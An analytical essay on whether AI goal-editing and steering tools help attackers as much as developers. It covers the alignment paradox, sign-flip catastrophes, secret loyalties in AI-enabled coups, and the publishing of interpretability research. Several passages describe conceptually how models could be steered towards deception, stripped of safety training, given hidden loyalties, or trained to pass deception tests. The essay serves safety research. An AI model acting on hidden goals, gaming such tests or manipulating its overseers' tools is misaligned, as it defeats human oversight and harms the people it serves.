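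One compromise is a system that accepts correction only from authorised people. This could work for instructions, which the system can evaluate before acting on them. But an edit to the weights takes effect whether or not the system would have agreed to it, and the new weights contain no record of who made it. Someone who can edit a system's goal may also be able to edit the part that checks for authority.

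Current models detect few edits and recover from even fewer, so by default they resist almost no corrections. This lets developers fix mistakes, but protection against malicious edits has to come mainly from controlling who can access the weights and activations.

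## Why might a tool for alignment also be a tool for misuse?

The worry that goal editing will serve attackers as well as developers rests on three premises:

1. A goal-editing tool installs whatever goal its user picks, good or bad.
2. A capable model represents harmful ends as well as good ones, so the user has harmful goals to pick from.
3. Someone who has the tool and access to a capable model wants a harmful end.

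If all three are true, someone can use the tool to make a capable model pursue a harmful goal. This symmetry argument doesn't show that a harmful goal is exactly as easy to set as a good one, or that the attacker couldn't have done the same harm without the tool.

### Does the content of the goal make a difference?

For an ideal tool, the first premise is true almost by definition. The developer who retargeted the route planner changed one stored coordinate, and would have made the same edit whether the new corner had a bakery or a bank vault. A company could limit the tool to a fixed menu of approved goals, but this would restrict the user without changing how the method works.

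Existing steering tools apply the same formula to every vector, whether the aim is alignment or misuse, but the results can differ. Raj found that steering up and steering down often have unequal effects. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

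A behaviour's content affects how easily a model can be steered towards it, but harmful behaviours aren't necessarily harder to steer towards. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and also simply told it to adopt them. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
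| Misalignment, such as deception and manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked well for dispositions but badly for identities that require specific knowledge. Its largest gains over prompting were for hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy. One possible reason is that safety training makes a model resist prompts to behave badly, which lowers the prompting score that steering is compared with. Steering also greatly reduced average relevance (44, compared with about 80 for prompting) and coherence (49, compared with about 88), so many of these steered models would not be very useful to someone who wanted to misuse them.

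### Do models represent harmful ends?

To refuse to help with a burglary, a model has to recognise that the request involves burglary. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that aligned chat models represent safe and harmful prompts in well-separated regions of their final layer.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides behavioural evidence for the same point. To validate a set of multiple-choice questions that each had an obviously misaligned answer, researchers gave them to GPT-5.2. It picked the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The result shows that a model can reliably identify bad conduct that it almost never displays.

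Retargeting a search would require much more than picking a bad answer from a list. An attacker has to find the right concept, just as a developer does, but the attacker's target may be simpler. For example, "as much money as possible in this account" is easier to express than "what is good for people".

Developers could try to make the second premise false by keeping harmful concepts out of a model. But the model would then lack useful abilities, since a model with no concept of fraud can't warn anyone about it.

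### Does anyone with access want a harmful end?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider misuse of an AI system by its users and by its designers. Some users will almost certainly have bad intentions, but users of a hosted model normally can't change its activations or weights, so designers are the more relevant group for goal editing.

Well-meaning designers may work under a government or company that coerces them. A thief who copies the weights gains the same powers as a designer, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe security breaches. The third premise is close to certain for a capable open-weight model, but much less certain for a model that a small, well-supervised team keeps to itself.

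### How alignment might enable misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go beyond the three premises and argue that alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every kind of thinking. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, because power is useful for most goals, but an aligned one might let whoever controls it dominate everyone else.

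Their central point is that misuse needs a system people can direct. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan through an AI that pursues something else. They think large-scale misuse of a completely unaligned system would be extremely hard, and in many cases perhaps impossible in practice. Alignment techniques remove this obstacle by making the system's behaviour predictable and useful.

The techniques also work on a system that someone has already aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that designers could overwrite an aligned system's goals through further training or representation engineering, the family of methods that includes activation steering. If so, giving a system good goals doesn't protect people from anyone who can edit those goals later. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback for training, acknowledged a similar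 problem when they wrote that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Ordinary training has the same effect in a milder form. A model that is more helpful and honest is also more forthcoming with dangerous information. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model without helpfulness and honesty would have been much less dangerous to begin with.

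A very capable agent might protect itself from misuse if it had that goal. But developers may not give it that goal, because customers want an assistant that does what they ask and safety researchers often want one that accepts correction. A system with little agency can't resist misuse at all, so making AI less agentic may reduce the risk from misalignment while raising the risk from misuse.

Nobody has shown that these methods can replace a goal, so the argument about overwriting goals is more convincing as a prediction about better tools than as a claim about current ones. The comparison with a completely unaligned system also exaggerates what goal editing would add, because today's models already follow written instructions well enough for many bad purposes. An attacker would gain from an edit mainly where the model would otherwise refuse or lose track of its instructions during a long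 task.

### Is the tradeoff unavoidable?

Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share his concern but don't think a definition can prove the danger exists.

A is the group whose goals the system is supposed to share. If A is one company, the system gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside the company, and the company can use the system against them. But A could include every being whose interests matter morally, which would leave nobody outside the group for the system to ignore. This protects everyone only if the system serves the group's goals jointly. If it obeyed each member separately, one member could still use it against another.

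Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power, but not enough for anyone to run a dictatorship with it. Or people might have enough control over a system to commit a single catastrophic act with it, but too little to prevent it from seizing power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the tradeoff depends on which techniques people develop and who uses them. They think it looks worse in practice than in theory. A broad and generous choice of A offers little protection if whoever holds the weights can replace it with a narrower one.

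### Static and dynamic alignment

A system has static alignment if its goals match its target group's current goals, and dynamic alignment if its goals continue to match as the group's goals change.

Suppose a shop owner wants her customer-service agent to keep customers informed about deliveries, and the agent shares this goal. Later, she decides to hide delays from them. An agent with static alignment keeps telling customers the truth, while one with dynamic alignment starts to hide the delays. If she had instead decided to stop the updates because customers were tired of the emails, the static agent would have kept sending them.

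According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, dynamic alignment allows more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse, because the system stays under its operator's control as the operator's plans develop. Static alignment can turn into misalignment as people's goals change. They leave open whether current training produces dynamic or static alignment. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions looks dynamic, while training it on one fixed set of preferences looks static.

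They describe two ways to get dynamic alignment, and goal editing could in principle provide both. The first is to give a system the goal of doing whatever its target group wants at the time, and aiming its search at "what the user intends" would roughly do that. The second is to update the system's goals reliably, which a developer could do by editing them again whenever she changed her mind. An edit towards a fixed target such as "keep customers informed" would produce static alignment, but anyone who could edit the system later could still change that target.

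### Safety work that might avoid the tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some safety work could reduce the risk of a takeover without making misuse easier. Their main technical candidate is robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. This research doesn't determine what that behaviour is, so they see no direct path from it to a misuse catastrophe. But they note that a perfectly robust system would be impossible to redirect, which is a problem if its original goals are bad. Robustness to unusual inputs also wouldn't necessarily protect a system from someone who edits its weights.

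They also suggest AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it tries to subvert its overseers. Another suggestion is to give systems goals with built-in limits. For example, a system asked to arrange a fun evening has less use for unlimited power than one asked to maximise pleasure. Many social measures also seem to reduce both risks, such as slowing races between developers or requiring outside experts to assess a system before release.

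Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research programme called worst-case AI safety, which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control of an AI's behaviour. Retargeting the search is close to the opposite, because its purpose is to give developers exact control over the AI's goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't conclude that people should abandon such work. A technique that slightly raised the risk of misuse but greatly lowered the risk of a takeover could still be worth using. The two also want papers on alignment techniques to include a short assessment of how someone might misuse those techniques.

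### The alignment paradox

In *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), Robert West and Roland Aydin argue that better-aligned models may be easier to turn towards the opposite values. They later published the paper as an opinion column.

Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, so a model that learns one also learns the other. As alignment improves, the network's representation of "good versus bad" becomes sharper and more separate from its other representations. An attacker could then flip the sign of that representation to reverse the model's behaviour on that one dimension and leave its skills intact.

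West and Aydin explain the geometry with questions that a model could answer neutrally or with a slant. Let v(x) be the network's internal state just before it gives a neutral answer to the prompt x. They claim that the states before slanted answers differ from it by a nearly constant vector C:

v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + C and v⁻(x) ≈ v(x) − C.

Since C is about the same for every prompt, it can serve as a steering vector in both directions.

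The paradox comes from how tightly the states cluster. Suppose a model comments on people's poems, and it flatters the poet whenever a certain number in its activations is above 0. That number averages −1 for prompts that call for a frank opinion and 1 for prompts that call for flattery, so the steering vector adds 2. In a well-aligned model, the number stays close to these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a poorly aligned one, the standard deviation is 2. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the model flatters this often when it should be frank:

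| Model | No steering | After adding 2 | After adding 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 2% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Poorly aligned | 31% | 69% | 99% |

Adding 2 almost completely reverses the well-aligned model's behaviour but only partly changes the poorly aligned model's. An attacker could get the same result from the poorly aligned model by steering it three times as strongly. In a real network, strong steering tends to damage the text, so an attacker would be able to reverse a well-aligned model's behaviour with less damage. However, the poorly aligned model flatters people 31% of the time without any attack, so an attacker has less need to steer it.

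The column applies the same reasoning to jailbreak prompts, which pressure a model into misbehaving, and to a second model that rewrites the first one's answers to fit opposing values.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

West and Aydin ask other researchers to formalise and investigate the paradox. A direct test would take one model at several stages of alignment training, build the same kind of steering vector at each stage, and compare how easily the vectors change the model's behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses a suitable measure, the slope of the line relating steering strength to the model's average preference for the target answer. If the paradox is real, steering towards bad behaviour should produce a steeper slope as alignment improves. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although *Understanding Unreliability of Steering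 Vectors in Language Models* lists a replication across training stages as future work.

The existing evidence mostly compares different behaviours, not different degrees of alignment. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) supports the geometric part of the argument. The activations for positive and negative examples formed two tight clusters when a behaviour was easy to steer, with no overlap along the line between their averages, but the clusters overlapped when it was hard to steer. Steering also worked better, and backfired on fewer inputs, when the activation differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

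Bas and Novak's results seem to contradict this, because the gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of just −0.045 with steering success. But a large gap doesn't guarantee a clean separation. The two poetry models have the same gap of 2 between their averages and differ only in how widely the numbers spread around them, so the spread alone explains why steering works differently on each. Bas and Novak also describe their measure both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it is hard to tell which one failed to predict success.

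*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) comes closest to comparing degrees of alignment. It reports that the more deeply a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to its original state when someone trains it in reverse. This resembles the paradox, but the original state is the model before alignment, which can continue almost any kind of text. The result therefore shows that a model can lose good values quickly, but not that it acquires the opposite ones.

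Some evidence supports the geometry, but the claim that alignment makes inversion easier is untested. That claim could be wrong if alignment training improved a model's behaviour without making its states cluster more tightly, or if, even before that training, models separated good from bad well enough for an attacker to exploit.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, including West, later proposed a remedy in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025): build values into a model from the first piece of training text instead of adding them at the end. Developers would rewrite the training data as the experiences of a single narrator. For example, the model would see an account by someone reading *Moby Dick*, not just the text. It would see simple ideas before hard ones, and learn facts from people who also convey values, such as a kind grandfather who explains forestry and the care of forests together.

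Aydin and colleagues hope this would make a model's knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate. In geometric terms, no single direction would represent "good versus bad" and little else, so reversing the model's values would also damage its abilities. They present the idea as food for thought and report no experiments. They concede that such a model might not adapt easily to new roles or very different objectives. If values were that hard to separate, well-meaning developers would also struggle to correct a value the model had learned wrongly.

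### One sign away from the worst outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) raises an older worry that covers accidents as well as attacks. It considers an AI that contains a complete and correct representation of human values, called V. A system that maximises V is very similar in design to one that maximises −V. The second system would use V to identify whatever people consider worst, and would seek it. Yudkowsky uses the term "hyperexistential catastrophe" for an AI outcome worse than everyone dying quickly.

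Suppose V assigns 100 to a world where people flourish, 0 to one where everyone dies quickly and −100 to one where everyone suffers indefinitely. With the correct sign, the system chooses the first world, but if a bug or an attacker reverses the sign, it chooses the third. If V scored the second and third worlds equally, a reversed sign would still be a disaster, but the system would have no particular reason to choose the third over the second.

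OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a similar bug on a small scale, in which a change to the training code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model wrote natural language while aiming for the lowest ratings. The people rating its text had been told to mark sexually explicit writing very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

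The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites this bug as a reason to doubt its poster's earlier assumption that the worst outcomes would require something like a miracle. The bug does show that a sign error can make a model competent at behaving badly. But the model was weak, nobody could mistake its output for success, and the error was in the training reward, not in a goal inside the network.

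Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the system's values, so that it treats a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst possible event. If the sign of those values flipped, the system would fill the universe with such papers instead of torturing anyone. He thinks a capable system would realise that the papers were only likely to exist because its own values singled them out, and would leave the decoy out of the next system it built. A decoy event that would have happened anyway might avoid this problem, if developers gave it little enough weight that the system didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

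His preferred solution is to leave complete human values out of early systems, especially the parts about fates worse than death. Developers would build a system for limited tasks and give death and everything worse the same label. This advice is hard to follow with language models, which learn what people dread from their training text. Developers can still choose a limited target for such a model, but an attacker who could edit its goal might be able to aim it at the concepts the developers avoided.

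Yudkowsky recommends this much caution only for hyperexistential catastrophes. A calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. He recommends the same approach to ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that could destroy it. A hyperexistential catastrophe requires an AI to single out particular terrible outcomes, so he thinks developers can stay far away from designs that would cause one.

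### Is the line between misuse and misalignment useful?

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who had worked on these questions at OpenAI, suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, on which the idea of a tradeoff depends. He expects that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to do something harmful on their own, and that the results will look much the same as when an AI starts doing it unprompted.

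He points out that the technical work also overlaps. Developers need similar equipment to monitor what an AI does and what its users do. Detecting an AI that behaves well until it changes its plans is much like detecting one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently.

The distinction can also mislead governments because it ignores who the actors are. People who worry about terrorists with biological weapons may want to restrict open-weight models. But if the main danger comes from states, which will have capable AI anyway, wider access might help with defence. Ngo therefore prefers to talk about misaligned coalitions, groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He says that nobody else needs to know, most of the time, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

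This is convincing for detection and defence. Someone who finds an agent working against its users needs to stop it, whether its goal came from a training accident or a malicious edit. But Ngo's examples all involve noticing or blocking bad behaviour, whereas goal editing gives the people who hold the tool more control over an AI. If the AI leads a misaligned coalition, an outsider could use the tool to take away the coalition's most capable member. If humans lead the coalition and hold the tool themselves, it makes their coalition stronger.

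## Is it as easy for an attacker as for a developer?

If goal editing worked reliably, an insider at an AI company could give a model a harmful goal about as easily as a good one. Outsiders would have a harder time, because they can edit only models they can download or steal. But they may need less from the edit, since someone who wants to cause harm can often settle for a crude goal that works some of the time.

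### Who can edit a model

Ordinary users of a hosted model can't edit its goal. At most, they can retrain it through the owner's service, and the owner can inspect the training examples and refuse the job.

A thief who copied the weights could edit them but would need the hardware to run them. Training a leading model already cost about $100 million by 2024, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, so the weights are worth stealing.

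Users of open-weight models don't have to steal anything, but they are limited by how capable those models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

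For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2. Each of these scores is uncertain by several points.

The lag varies by date and skill. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cybersecurity was 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The newsletter Interconnects warns that such indices give an incomplete picture, because they test coding with a simple, standard set-up instead of the software that models are trained to work with.

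An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for his plan, even if better ones exist. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model months behind the best closed models, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. It started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and each attack cost about $1,000.

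The lag therefore gives defenders some time to prepare for a new capability, but it doesn't keep it from attackers. The hardware requirement doesn't last long either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of leading models within a year. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back.

Protecting one model's weights also doesn't prevent someone from misusing the method on another model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even if a company's AGI stayed aligned, someone could use the same alignment techniques to give a different AGI malicious goals.

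### What an attacker gains from goal editing

Anyone with the weights already has other ways to misuse a model. Researchers have removed the safety training of open-weight models with small edits to their internals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite safety training, which they compare to a "shallow behavioral gloss". Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing therefore gains little from a tool that sets goals precisely. Steering isn't clearly better than prompting for other bad behaviour either, since the gains that Bas and Novak found came with much less coherent answers.

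Developers can prompt and retrain too, but these methods don't tell them whether a model behaves well because it has the intended goal or for some other reason that might stop applying after release. Most attackers don't need to know this. A fraudster, for example, only needs the model to write convincing letters. Reliable goal editing would therefore usually help developers more than attackers.

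The exception is an attacker who wants to give an AI a lot of power for a long time. A dictator who replaced his army with AI systems would need to know that they were loyal, and good behaviour in tests wouldn't be enough to reassure him, just as it isn't enough for an alignment researcher. He would gain as much from goal editing as any developer. Such attackers are rare, but they could do the most damage.

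### Making open weights harder to tamper with

Developers who publish a model's weights can try to build in safeguards that survive later changes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of retraining intended to remove them. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that such defences are very hard to test and can easily look more durable than they are.

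In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got stronger results by leaving material about biological threats out of the training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, more than ten times better than the earlier defences they compared, and showed no damage to unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

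These defences protect a model's refusals or keep certain knowledge out of it, but they don't prevent changes to its goal. Missing knowledge would limit what a retargeted model could do in one dangerous field, but it would barely hinder someone who wanted the model to steal money.

### Stating the goal

Many harmful goals are simpler to specify than good ones. A developer who wants a delivery agent to bring parcels to customers quickly also wants it to obey traffic laws, respect people's privacy and stop when someone tells it to. She may not think of every condition like these in advance. A thief who wants the agent to bring the parcels to his garage can leave out most of these conditions.

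An attacker's advantage is smaller if his aim is complicated. Someone who wanted an AI to run a country for him couldn't express this as a quantity to maximise. He would want the system to understand his intentions and adapt as they changed, which is nearly the same target as "what the user intends". Wentworth considers that target easier to express than human values. If developers learned to aim a search at it, an attacker would only have to make himself the user.

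Developers can also make their task easier by choosing a modest target, such as Herd's "do what I mean, and check with me". A system with that goal still needs some protection against users who mean harm, so part of the difficulty remains, because developers have to decide whom the system should obey.

### How often the edit has to work

A developer needs an edited goal to hold in every situation the system meets, while an attacker may need it to work only once. Suppose an edited model follows its new goal with probability p in each decision, independently of the others. It then follows the goal in all n decisions with probability pⁿ, and at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

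| Chance of success in one decision | Success in all of 100 decisions | At least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 0% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.003% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 90% | Almost 100% |

An edit that works 20% of the time would be useless to a developer but good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Even an edit that works 99% of the time would probably fail the developer at least once in 100 decisions. The highest success rate that Vetter and colleagues reached by steering a single feature was 62%, which would be far too unreliable for a developer installing a good disposition but might be enough for someone installing a bad one.

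The calculation exaggerates the attacker's advantage in some cases. Failures aren't really independent, so an edit that fails once may fail every time in similar situations. Some attacks also require many successful steps. If a fraud takes 50 steps and the model has an independent 95% chance of following the attacker's goal at each one, it completes all 50 only about 8% of the time.

The consequences of failure differ too. An attacker with his own copy of the model can practise in private, but a failed attempt on a real target may get him caught. A developer can catch some failures with monitoring or human approval, but if she gives a very capable system control over something important, a single failure could be disastrous.

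### Detecting a malicious edit

The tools that help people set goals could also help them discover that someone else has set one. In the simplest case, a company that downloads a model can check it without interpretability, by calculating a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) and comparing it with the one the developer published. This detects any tampering after publication, but not a malicious goal that the developer put there.

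In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warn that a leader could have AI systems built with a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve an institution but actually serve the leader. Coups have so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that replaced those people would remove this obstacle. If the systems also helped develop their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

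Someone could give a model a secret loyalty through ordinary training, without goal editing. Marks and colleagues gave their model its hidden objective that way. Better tools for reading goals would help auditors find a loyalty regardless of how it was introduced, so in this respect interpretability favours defenders.

The researchers who found traces of that hidden objective with the Jacobian lens knew which words to look for. Auditors searching for a loyalty would also have a clue, because it must be to somebody. But the lens can show only single tokens, and most people's full names are longer than that. A loyalty to "whoever holds this office" might involve no name at all.

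Auditors also need access to the model. An insider who has given the model a secret loyalty may be able to control who inspects it, and the tools protect nobody if only the suspects can use them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies at least to publish enough about how they train their models for outsiders to see how they balance their own interests against those of users and everyone else.

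Open weights would let anyone examine a model's internals. They make misuse by outsiders easier, but they also support safety research by independent groups and may prevent a few people from controlling all the powerful systems. A policy on open weights therefore has to weigh the risk of misuse by outsiders against the risk of leaving control to a few insiders.

### Should researchers publish their methods?

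How much each side benefits also depends on who knows the methods. Researchers have argued since at least 2022 about whether to publish interpretability work. Most of the argument is about whether a better understanding of neural networks could help companies build more powerful AI before anyone can align it, rather than about malicious retargeting.

Nicholas Kross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, calls interpretability work dangerous when it makes AI more capable without making it more aligned. By his rules of thumb, a project is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of an AI's thoughts but no reliable way to change them, and less dangerous if it is part of a method for steering the AI. He treats Wentworth's proposal as an example of interpretability that could help.

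For malicious retargeting, the order is roughly the reverse, because an attacker needs a tool that steers the model and gains little from one that only reads its goals. One commenter on Kross's essay worried that people could use better steering to mass-produce fake news with a consistent ideology. Another described a scenario in which powerful people use AI they control to stay in power. A researcher who considered only Kross's danger could end up publishing the tools attackers most want.

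Kross also imagines an interpretability lab deciding how much to share. If it shares nothing, its work can't make other companies' models safer. If it shares results with a few leading companies, he expects them to use the results to improve their products. If it publishes everything, every other company can do the same. He conceded in 2023 that in practice companies seemed to ignore most interpretability research, but Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini.

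Another critic compares interpretability to the American space programme. Landing a rocket at a chosen place on the Moon required much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, but the people working on it could think of themselves as explorers. Interpretability researchers may likewise believe they are doing pure safety work while companies fund it because it improves their products. The analogy gives researchers a good reason to be suspicious of their own motives, but it doesn't show which use will dominate. Some of the space programme's technology, such as the spacesuits, had little military value.

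### The case for openness

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) argues that most interpretability tools help alignment more than they help capabilities. He borrows the idea from biosecurity, where a vaccine against a whole family of viruses helps defenders without giving attackers anything new. If a tool revealed that an AI was dangerous, the AI's developers could turn it off at once, but to make it more capable, they would still have to invent an improvement. He also thinks people can improve AI by trial and error, but probably can't align it without understanding it in detail.

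A commenter replied that the benefit varies by tool. A tool that reveals little may do more harm than good if an advanced AI has read about it online and learned to manipulate what it shows. Hobbhahn acknowledges that some tools carry a substantial risk, and suggests sharing those results with a select group.

His argument works best for tools that read a model. Defenders get their advantage from the extra step between understanding an AI and improving it. A finished tool for editing goals would have no such step, so an attacker with a suitable model could use it immediately.

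The two uses are also hard to separate, because someone can try using a probe's direction as a steering vector. Publishing a detector for a harmful goal might therefore help people install that goal, although Yap's experiments show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee successful steering.

### Publishing to some people first

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) conclude that no single rule fits all work. Publication lets more people build on a result, exposes it to criticism and attracts newcomers to the field. But a result might also directly suggest a better design, inspire someone else's capabilities work, or help developers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. However, at least two capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's research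 on induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, as a main motivation.

They recommend choosing the audience to suit the risk. A researcher with a basic insight into how networks work could send it to a few trusted people first, then perhaps post it on a forum for alignment researchers, and only later submit it to a conference. They consider detection methods, such as probes, less risky. They also warn that nobody can take back a published idea, and that a few important results probably account for most of the benefit and harm, so a researcher who has safely published five minor papers can't conclude that a major one will be safe.

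They also raise a worry that applies directly to hidden goals. If researchers publish all their tests for deception, companies might train models to pass them, and the models could remain deceptive in ways the tests don't cover. This is a reason to hold back some detection tools, even though detection mainly helps defenders.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked several researchers for their opinions. One thought publishing almost everything was straightforwardly good. Stephen Casper pointed out that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable, but named model-editing tools as an exception. He and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may be better not to do it. Nanda nevertheless wants a large, open field and supports using interpretability to make systems easier to steer, although he expects this to also improve capabilities.

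### Secrecy and its costs

Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, takes the most cautious position of those who want the research to continue. He thought the field wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, but expected researchers to find them before learning enough to prevent a disaster. He wanted researchers to stop publishing before they reached those insights, and instead share their work within a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use it to advance capabilities.

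A commenter answered that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it depends more on good software tools, secrecy does much more harm, because such tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then inspect their models fairly easily. Another commenter warned that caution could leave the most capable systems to teams that share freely and expect alignment to happen without deliberate effort.

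The evidence up to 2024 was mixed. In a discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant said that several papers had credited interpretability for capability advances, but that none of these had lasted as models grew. He considered this weak evidence, because few advances of any kind last and a single lasting one could matter a great deal. Another participant objected that interpretability had done just as little for alignment, and could name only one new alignment method, activation addition, which an attacker could also use.

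The replies in favour of openness are fairly convincing for research that helps people understand models or detect tampering. They are weaker for a method that could reliably retarget capable models, because attackers could apply it to open weights within months. If researchers found such a method, Hobbhahn and Chan's approach of sharing it with a small circle first would be reasonable. But that circle would probably include the insiders who could do the most harm with the method, so they would need supervision from people outside their companies.

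The table compares the two uses on the assumption that goal editing works.

| Factor | Developer | Attacker | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full access to her own models, including the best closed ones | The same for insiders and thieves; others have open-weight models, about four months behind | Developer, except against insiders and thieves |
| Alternatives | Prompting and retraining, which leave the model's real goal uncertain | Prompting and retraining, which are often enough | Editing usually adds more for the developer |
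| Stating the goal | Many conditions, some of them easy to overlook | Few conditions for a narrow aim, many for an ambitious one | Attacker, if the aim is narrow |
| Tolerance for error | The goal must hold almost every time | One success may be enough | Attacker, except in long plans |
| Detection | Can inspect models for tampering and hidden goals | Can run an edited copy in private; an insider may control who inspects the model | Developer, if independent people have access |
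| Published methods | More people improve and check the tools | Can apply editing tools to open-weight models | Developer for reading tools, unclear for editing tools |
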